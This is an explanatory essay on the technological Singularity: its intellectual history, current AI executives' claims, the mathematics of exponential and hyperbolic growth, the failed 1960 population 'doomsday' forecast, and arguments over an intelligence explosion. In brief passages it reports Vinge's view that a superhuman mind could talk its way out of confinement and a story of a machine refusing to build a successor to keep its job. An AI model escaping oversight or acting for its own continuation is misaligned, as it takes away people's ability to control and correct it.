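# The Singularity and the "digital god": what AI believers claim and what the language does

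## Where the idea came from and who holds it now

The technological singularity, usually called "the Singularity", is a predicted point at which machine intelligence transforms human life faster than people can foresee. For decades, it was mainly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and small circles of enthusiasts who made this prediction. Today the heads of the companies that build the most advanced AI models repeat it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman's predictions included nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold.

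In the same interview, Altman asked governments to limit how intelligent AI models may become relative to people. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI with little or no human help. He was not very confident that people could start the full process without harming themselves. Who sets those limits is one of the most important political questions if he is right about what is coming. Governments and investors who take him at his word risk planning around a mistake.

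Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Developers could in principle reach AGI and get no further, so a forecast of AGI is not necessarily a forecast of superintelligence. An AI believer is someone who expects superintelligence to arrive soon and change the human condition, for good or ill. The term includes campaigners who want to close AI laboratories because they think superintelligence will soon kill everyone, but not people who only expect chatbots to speed up office work.

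### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of the Singularity predates the term, and a version of it appeared in John W. Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution". In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage near the start of a timeline of such arguments.

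The word "singularity" comes from a memorial essay that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of electronic computing, who had died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote the words as von Neumann's own, but they are Ulam's paraphrase. Ulam gives the idea one sentence, just after a remark by von Neumann that people might one day lose their present curiosity about science, and he doesn't mention thinking machines. Ulam also writes that von Neumann correctly guessed most of the events leading to the Second World War, but then thought another calamity was extremely likely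 soon after it, and none came.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism. Good (1962) imagined engineers who start by building a machine with only a lizard's potential for thought. For a far larger sum they could probably match a human baby, and for slightly more a baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, which would lead to an "explosive development in science". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion" and opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought someone would probably do so within the twentieth century. He added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep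 it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Ulam's word with Good's mechanism. He had used the term in a 1983 magazine column, but the text that spread was his talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind. He himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would get a glut of riches they could not absorb. He also considered routes other than AI. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their machines through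 closer interfaces, or biologists might improve the human brain.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in a bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). He bases his forecast on historical curves of technical progress, which he takes to be exponential, and expects people to merge with their technology. "Our mortality will be in our own hands", he promises readers. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) sets the date at 2045 and predicts that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. Ulam's sentence was too vague to be proved wrong, but several of Kurzweil's claims could be, so his version is more useful to test.

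### From a mailing list to the companies

Science-fiction writers met the problem early because their job was to write specific stories about what technology might do. According to Vinge, more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future" because, if minds cleverer than any human were coming soon, no human author could portray them convincingly.

In the 1990s, the Extropians ran an email list where people discussed the same future as a practical project. The Extropians were mostly libertarians and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology). The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* lists digital cash, smart drugs, nanotechnology, mind-uploading, immortality, the Singularity and "how much the Government sucked" among their interests. The list was small, but *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Kurzweil among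 its notable members, along with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Max More, a leading Extropian, wrote in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that most of current transhumanism grew out of the group. He added, a little ruefully, that his own organisation came before Silicon Valley gave millions to its offshoots. More has an obvious stake in that claim, but people with no wish to flatter the Extropians also take their influence seriously. Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, and Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, both explained on the Financial Times podcast Tech Tonic why it worries them. The old members are still debating, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported that More, Yudkowsky and two others met online in January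 2026 to argue about the future of AI.

Some members called themselves Singularitarians. An Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined the word in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept, but it soon came to mean an activist who works to bring the Singularity about. Yudkowsky set out the creed in 2000 in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which described the Singularity as a secular event that is possible and beneficial, and that adherents should work for. Kurzweil later defined the term more loosely, as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

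Also in 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up the development of superintelligence. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that a very intelligent machine would automatically be kind, and he turned to the problem of how to make it kind. The institute organised a yearly Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012 and later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

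These circles are linked to the companies through personal acquaintance and money. *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky shaped the technology investor Peter Thiel's early AI investments, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped to connect the company with Thiel. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, and Google bought it in 2014. Thiel also encouraged Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, towards ambitious "hard tech", including AI. Hagey counts their conversations about DeepMind's progress among the influences behind OpenAI.

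Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015, gives a different account of its origin. In a December 2026 podcast interview, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) presents in Chinese translation, he says he fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over the danger of AI escaping control. Musk says Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly prefers his own species. He says he then set up OpenAI as an open-source non-profit to counterbalance Google, so that at least one central organisation would care about humanity's future. This is only Musk's side of a private quarrel, and he now competes with both companies. His account does fit with Hagey's, though, since in both DeepMind's progress gave people a reason to start a rival.

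Vinge anticipated that kind of reasoning in 1993, when he argued that the advantages of automation are so great that forbidding it merely ensures someone else gets it first. A person who accepts this and fears superintelligence has a motive to build it before less careful people do. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, another competitor, in 2021, partly out of concern about safety.

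The technical methods of modern AI came largely from university research on neural networks rather than from transhumanists, and many of the engineers who improved them had never heard of the Extropians. Yudkowsky and his circle gave the founders a reason to aim at superintelligence at a time when few respectable researchers would use the word. They also introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor.

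### The present believers

By the summer of 2026 several company heads were saying that the Singularity had already begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected their statements that August. These are the people whose words come up most often in the argument, with their positions as of December 2026:

- Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI. In July 2026 he said "We are now, like, in the singularity", five months before he placed humanity on its eve.
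- Elon Musk is chief executive of Tesla, the founder of SpaceX and the head of its AI business, SpaceXAI. He has argued since January 2026 that the Singularity is under way.
- Demis Hassabis is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of Google DeepMind, whose daily management he gave up in 2026. He puts humanity in "the foothills of the singularity".
- Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential".
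- Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips on which most AI companies depend.
- Larry Page co-founded Google and gave up the top job at Alphabet in 2019. His views on AI reach the public mainly through Musk's retelling.

Sanders points out that there is no agreed measurable threshold for the Singularity. This makes Altman's two statements easier to understand, because they are hard to reconcile if the Singularity is an event with a date.

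Career choices are also evidence of belief. When Hassabis changed jobs, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues left to start Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine-learning research and to try its system first on its own designs. Another start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Axios treats the upheaval at Google as the clearest institutional sign yet that AI's builders see something extraordinary ahead. That seems a fair reading of what they believe, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because in a boom investors will fund such ventures whether or not the forecast is sound. Axios adds that humans still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

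Believers differ most over what superintelligence will do to people. Some expect something close to paradise, as the young Yudkowsky did. Kurzweil comes near this view. He describes a world that has overcome poverty and pollution, where people live as long as they like, although he calls the Singularity neither utopian nor dystopian and worries at length about engineered viruses. The science-fiction writer David Brin (1998) shared some of this hope, but with a parent's mixed feelings, and found it poignant to picture his descendants "living almost like gods".

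Others expect catastrophe, and Yudkowsky has become the best-known of them. When he changed his mind, he gave up only the assumption that cleverness brings benevolence. He still thought that people could build a machine far cleverer than themselves and that its arrival would settle the fate of the species.

Most of the company heads think the outcome depends on what people do beforehand. Altman's call for limits makes sense only if it does. Musk told his interviewer that humans may be only a start-up program for digital superintelligence, and that total machine intelligence could exceed biological intelligence millions of times over. He hopes for a superintelligence that protects humanity, and he wants copies of human knowledge on the Moon and Mars in case things go badly. Vinge took a similar position in 1993. He thought the Singularity was unavoidable if it was possible, and that it could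 end in human extinction, but he also wrote that "we are the initiators" and could influence the starting conditions.

The hopeful, the fearful and the undecided all assume that superintelligence is coming. A warning that it will kill everyone is not evidence that it is coming, though it can sound like independent confirmation when it comes from someone who would prefer to be wrong. If superintelligence never arrives, the long lives Kurzweil predicts and the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicts both lose their expected cause. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder whose law about shrinking transistors people often cite in favour of the Singularity, thought the Singularity would never happen.

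## Three meanings of "the Singularity"

People use "the singularity" to mean a process of accelerating change, an event that happens at a particular time, or a limit on what anyone can foresee. Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman may not mean the same thing by it. Hassabis puts humanity in the foothills of the singularity, which suggests a process that has already begun and will speed up, while Altman puts humanity on the eve of it, which suggests an event still to come.

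Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people muddled together different meanings of "the Singularity". He sorted these into three schools, each with a modest "core claim" and a "strong claim" that goes further.

| School | Main advocate | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology feeds on itself, so change comes faster than past experience leads people to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
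| Event horizon | Vinge | Minds better than human ones will make a future that differs in kind from the past | Nobody can predict that future without being at least as intelligent as those minds |
| Intelligence explosion | Good | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and machines reach superintelligence before physical limits stop them |

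Yudkowsky, who counted himself in the third school, observed that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. Under the strong form of Vinge's view, no one can make that forecast, because it means outguessing a superior mind. Under the strong form of Good's view, the forecast is far too slow, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons. Yudkowsky called the usual blend of all three views "Singularity paste".

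Even the core claims can be true separately. Computers could keep getting faster and cheaper for a century while people designed every one of them. That would be accelerating change without an intelligence explosion, and it would be fairly easy to predict because the trend would be steady.

Good's runaway would start when someone builds a machine that designs better machines than people can. That could happen even after fifty years of slow progress, if a researcher then found the right method. Whether each machine would go on to design a better one depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and we can learn little about that from the history of computer prices.

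Vinge's limit requires only a kind of mind whose thinking people cannot follow, even if that mind never builds a successor. If biologists could raise children far cleverer than anyone now alive, the parents would struggle to predict what sort of world those children would want, even if technology kept improving at its present pace.

A chart of falling computing costs is good evidence for acceleration, weak evidence for an explosion, and hardly any evidence about whether people can predict what comes next. Someone who hears that the Singularity has begun needs to know which of these claims the speaker means before weighing the evidence.

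### Why Kurzweil's curve has no special date

Kurzweil calls his version the law of accelerating returns. He argues in his 2005 book that engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so information technology improves by a roughly constant percentage each year. Any single technique improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off. Kurzweil expects a new technique to replace it each time, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so overall performance keeps rising.

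Growth by a constant percentage is exponential growth. Its equation is

dx/dt = kx

where x is the growing quantity, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, dx/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The solution is x = x₀·exp(kt), where x₀ is the starting amount. The doubling time is about 0.69/k, and it never changes. The quantity eventually becomes enormous, but on every date it is still an ordinary finite number.

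An exponential curve also has the same shape everywhere. If the graph is redrawn to end ten years earlier, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, the "knee" where the curve seems to turn sharply upwards moves back ten years too. Someone at any point on the curve would see slow growth in the past and steep growth ahead.

Kurzweil adds that success attracts money and talent, which raises the percentage. If the percentage also grows exponentially, the doubling time shrinks and x climbs much faster, but it still never reaches infinity on any date. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that growth will stay finite in strict mathematical terms and will look like a rupture only to people who have not merged with their machines.

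Kurzweil's date of 2045 therefore comes from a threshold he chose, not from the shape of the curve. A quantity that starts at x₀ and grows exponentially at rate k reaches a level L at time ln(L/x₀)/k, and Kurzweil set L at a billion times the human intelligence of 2005. If machine intelligence doubles every year, making the threshold a thousand times higher or lower moves the Singularity about ten years later or earlier.

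Thresholds can matter. Water boils at 100 degrees, for example, but the reason lies in its chemistry, and a cook could not work it out just by watching the thermometer climb. Kurzweil needs a comparable reason why a billionfold increase matters, and he can't get one from the curve.

Growth that levels off does have a special date, the midpoint of the S-curve, when it is fastest. The Extropians' old FAQ defined the Singularity as that moment, when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky rejected the definition in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post because it included no argument, and he asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition.

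For a curve that goes to infinity on a definite date, the percentage growth rate must itself rise with the size of the thing that is growing. This is hyperbolic growth:

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε), with ε greater than zero

Dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating gives

1/x^ε = 1/x₀^ε − εkt

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes. When it hits zero, x is infinite, and that happens at the time

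T = 1/(εk·x₀^ε)

The doubling times show why. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at first by 2 per cent a year, with ε equal to 1, its first doubling takes 25 years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series fits into 50 years.

The date T is very sensitive to ε. From the same starting point, the curve reaches infinity in 500 years if ε is 0.1 and in 5,000 years if ε is 0.01. If ε is exactly zero, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. A forecaster with a few decades of untidy data would find it hard to tell 0.01 from zero. Since a real quantity can't become infinite, a hyperbolic curve can show at most that the trend must break before T, not what will break it.

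### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is of human population growth, in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Von Foerster and his colleagues started from the usual assumption in biology that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in milk bottles. They suspected that humans were different because they can talk to each other and cooperate. A larger human population might form a more effective coalition against nature, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

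To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. In the notation above, ε is about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years.

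Under this formula, each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also gave an attractive argument for trusting its result. It calculated that Charlemagne, with the population evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Its own forecast extended the curve only 4 per cent beyond the last observation.

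The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The predicted date, 2026.87, does fall in the middle of November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The World Bank's counts, which the American data service FRED publishes in FRED's *Population, Total for World*, allow a comparison with what happened.

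| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

People disagree about when the formula failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s. The later date makes the formula look more accurate than it was. Its estimates had been too low for decades before they overtook the true population around 1994. The formula's total was almost exactly right that year, but it had the population growing by 3 per cent annually, when real growth was about 1.5 per cent.

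Population growth had begun to slow much earlier. According to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), the growth rate peaked at 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, three years after von Foerster and his colleagues published, and is now about 0.9 per cent. The cause was the demographic transition. When health improves, fewer children die and the population grows rapidly. Parents later have smaller families, and growth slows again.

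Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation indeed has no term for choice, but the criticism is a little hard on the paper, because von Foerster and colleagues ended it by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate and bringing the average family down to just over two children. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate today is roughly half what it was in 1960.

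Javier Birchenall looked back on the 1960 "doomsday" paper in the journal *Science* in 2026. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks Birchenall missed its tone. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha calls the paper tongue-in-cheek, a way of showing that people should act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it. Rocha admires von Foerster, who supported his early career, but the paper's subtitle backs his reading by making the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

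The predicted day has now passed. DeGeurin (2026) reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that about 8.3 billion people were alive shortly before it, and that demographers in dozens of countries were worried about too few births. The prediction's margin of error runs until 2032, but by 2025 the formula already gave nearly twelve times the actual population.

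Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and found that the steep hyperbola describes only the period from about 1700 to 2000. Growth before then was much slower and followed a different curve. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The hyperbola for 1700 to 2000 still reaches infinity in 2030, close to the original date, but the actual population has fallen below it since 2000.

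Yakovenko then replaced the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. His new curve fitted three centuries of data well, but its forecast seems to have failed in about a year. The World Bank's figure for 2025 was already 8.22 billion and rising by about 75 million a year, so the world must have passed his maximum within months unless growth stopped suddenly. United Nations demographers expect a peak of around 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

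The failure of the 1960 formula doesn't refute the idea of a technological Singularity. In *1960* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander reads von Foerster's curve as the result of a loop in which more people produced more technology, which in turn supported more people. The loop stalled when greater prosperity stopped leading people to have more children. Alexander suggests that AI could restart it by turning money into researchers. His argument depends on whether AI can do this. The curve's good fit to two thousand years of population data can't settle that question, because it didn't guarantee that the curve would hold for even the next ten years.

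### Whose predictions fail, and about what

Vinge's Singularity is the point at which forecasting fails, regardless of the shape of any curve. He reasoned that people forecast human history from what they know of human minds, and that this stops working once other minds are in charge. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". As for what would happen a month or two later, he said he had only analogies to offer, and pointed to the rise of humankind.

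On this view, the limit on prediction applies to people today. Superhuman minds might foresee their own future quite well, and anyone who lived through the change would learn about it as it happened. People have long faced this kind of limit. A farmer in 1500 could not have forecast antibiotics or the internet, yet no historian could name the year beyond which the farmer could no longer predict. Because the limit moves forward as time passes, it is hard to describe as an event.

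Vinge's answer is that he means a much bigger gap, like the one between people and animals. But he also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs much faster, perhaps a million times faster. People could have reached its conclusions with enough time. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's experience would produce any human insight. His limit on prediction is convincing mainly for strong superhumanity, and he admitted that it is hard to say exactly what that would be like.

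Whether the strong claim holds also depends on what people are trying to predict. Yudkowsky illustrated the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post that to know where Deep Blue would move, you must play at its level. That is true of the moves, but predicting the result doesn't require that skill. A spectator who barely knew the rules could have confidently bet on Deep Blue against a club player, because the spectator would know that its programmers had built it to win and that it was very good at winning.

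A spectator who knows the rules of chess can also exclude some moves. A bishop that starts on a white square stays on white squares, however brilliant the player. The laws of physics should similarly constrain a superintelligence, at least where physicists have got them right.

So we can say something about what happens after the Singularity, but only with the kind of knowledge the spectator had. Someone who promises that superintelligence will end ageing must have reason to think that biology allows it, and that the machine will try to do it or its owners can make it try. Neither follows from the machine being very clever. Someone who predicts extinction must also explain what the machine's aims would be.

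The strong form of Vinge's claim rules out both forecasts. If the future is absolutely unpredictable, Kurzweil has no basis for promising readers that their mortality will be in their own hands. Vinge didn't keep to the strong form himself. He argued that people could not keep a superhuman mind confined, because it would think so much faster than they do that its "helpful advice" would eventually set it free. He thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would then favour the dangerous ones. He also guessed that some minds of roughly human ability might become components of larger ones. These are forecasts about life after the Singularity, and he reached them by ordinary reasoning about speed and competition. They may well be right, but making them assumes that the future is at least partly predictable.

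The limit on foresight becomes misleading when a speaker invokes it selectively. He may say that no human mind could know how a superintelligence would cure ageing, yet be certain that it will. Those positions can be consistent, as they are for the chess spectator. But the certainty has to rest on evidence about what the machine will be able to do and what it will aim at, and ignorance of its methods doesn't add to that evidence.

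### The black-hole comparison

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in a 1983 column, where he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the "event horizon", which in physics is the edge of a black hole, not its centre.

A black hole's event horizon is the boundary that no light or other signal can cross from the inside. For a black hole that doesn't spin, its radius is 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass and c is the speed of light. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a radius of about three kilometres. The singularity lies inside the horizon, where the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, give infinite values. Most physicists take these infinities as a sign that the theory no longer works there.

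Physicists can therefore calculate much of what an astronaut would meet inside an event horizon, even though no one outside could see it or receive a report. Kurzweil relies on this in his book when he says that people can reason about the Singularity just as they reason about the inside of a black hole. But physicists use a theory that has passed many tests outside black holes, while Kurzweil uses trends from a period when humans did all the inventing.

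Vinge was making a different claim, that our models stop working, and the singularity at the centre of a black hole is a better comparison for that. The lack of signals from the future is not special to the Singularity, since people receive none from next Tuesday either and can still plan for it.

An astronaut who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing its event horizon. If the Singularity were like that, people could pass the point of no return without noticing, and well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether they had passed it. Anyone who announces that the Singularity has begun can also use this comparison to explain why nobody else can see it.

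The comparison also makes the idea sound more precise than it is. An astronomer can calculate where a black hole's horizon is from its mass, but nobody has a formula for the point where human foresight ends. And while an astronaut inside the horizon cannot escape, engineers can decide to stop building a machine, although Vinge expected their competitors to carry on.

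## The argument that AI will improve itself faster and faster

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can. This would start an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing better machines.

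The first step is true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats everyone at designing machines. But the definition doesn't show that people can build such a machine, or that each machine will find a large enough improvement on itself. A machine could be better at design than any human engineer and still produce only a slightly better successor.

Good guessed that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also answered two objections. The first came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless because having children is an easier way to make a human brain. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. The second came from a science-fiction story in which a machine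 refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. Good suggested that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Neither reply deals with whether improvements get harder to find, which has become the main dispute.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers numbered the premises so that critics would have to say which one they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that:

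1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. Once there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so he claims much less about timing than Kurzweil does. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them.

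Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines all three, but its definitions assume that intelligence is a single quantity that people can compare across very different systems. Chalmers then shows how to drop that assumption by starting from programming ability instead. If a system that is better at programming can always build a successor that is better again by at least the same proportion, programming ability will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it. The argument still has to establish which abilities those are. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would rise with programming ability than that the ability to be happy would.

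Chalmers has two arguments that people will build AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. The most important objection he leaves open is that the brain may not be purely mechanical, in which case engineers might be unable to copy what matters, though he sees little evidence for this. John Searle and others object that a machine could behave intelligently and understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, which is reasonable here because a machine that understood nothing could still design a better machine. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. AI systems now write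 most of the code at the companies that build them, so the premise that people will build human-level AI looks much more plausible than it did then.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on the method people use to build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if engineers can easily improve it to produce a more intelligent system. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning, which AI companies now use, is probably extendible.

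A stronger objection today is that AI models have learned largely from human writing and may level off near human ability. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, take this objection seriously. They expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028, and they doubt that people can write useful demonstrations for a machine better than they are. But they reply that newer models also learn from their own attempts, when an automatic check shows which ones succeeded. This works well in mathematics and coding. In biology the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, so AI could far exceed people in some fields long before it does in others.

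The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the machines keep improving but never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first.

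Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He says a relatively small difference in design ability explains why Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries remained. The example therefore can't show that large gains would continue through many generations of machines. The example also equates intelligence with design ability, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

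David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the idea that their growth would keep accelerating until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim is improbable at the outset and so needs strong evidence. He cites physical limits, bottlenecks and the way good ideas tend to become harder to find. In the 1950s, for example, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one.

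Many defenders of the explosion accept that ideas get harder to find, but one of Thorstad's own examples shows that progress can continue anyway. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving on schedule because companies spent far more money and hired far more people. Thorstad calls such increases unsustainable, and they probably are while every researcher is a human who needs decades of education. But if software does the research, each improvement to the software also adds to the supply of research. The outcome then depends on whether that supply grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

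Thorstad also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds in a player's favour by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. This weakens the survey as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Chalmers had already warned that an explosion on one scale of intelligence can disappear on another. Thorstad has a stronger case when he asks believers to say which scale they mean. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

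Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or the machines would decide to stop. He discussed this with staff and cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the US government would not block the technology, because a foreign power might then get it first. In December 2026, Altman asked for limits on self-improvement, which would be an obstacle of this kind.

### When research outruns its own difficulty

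Economists have a simple way to compare the supply of research with its difficulty. Let S be the quality of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let R be all the research done so far. In suitable units,

S = R^r

The exponent r is called the returns to research. Doubling the cumulative research doubles the quality if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and less than doubles it if r is below 1.

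Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that the amount done each month is proportional to S. For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI doing it is twice as productive. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. The table starts each case with a doubling that takes 12 months.

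| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | about 6 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | about 53 years |

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to about 110 months, so growth is again hyperbolic. If r is 0.7, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Even in the explosive case, progress would be undramatic in the early years, since the fourth doubling would still take more than eight months.

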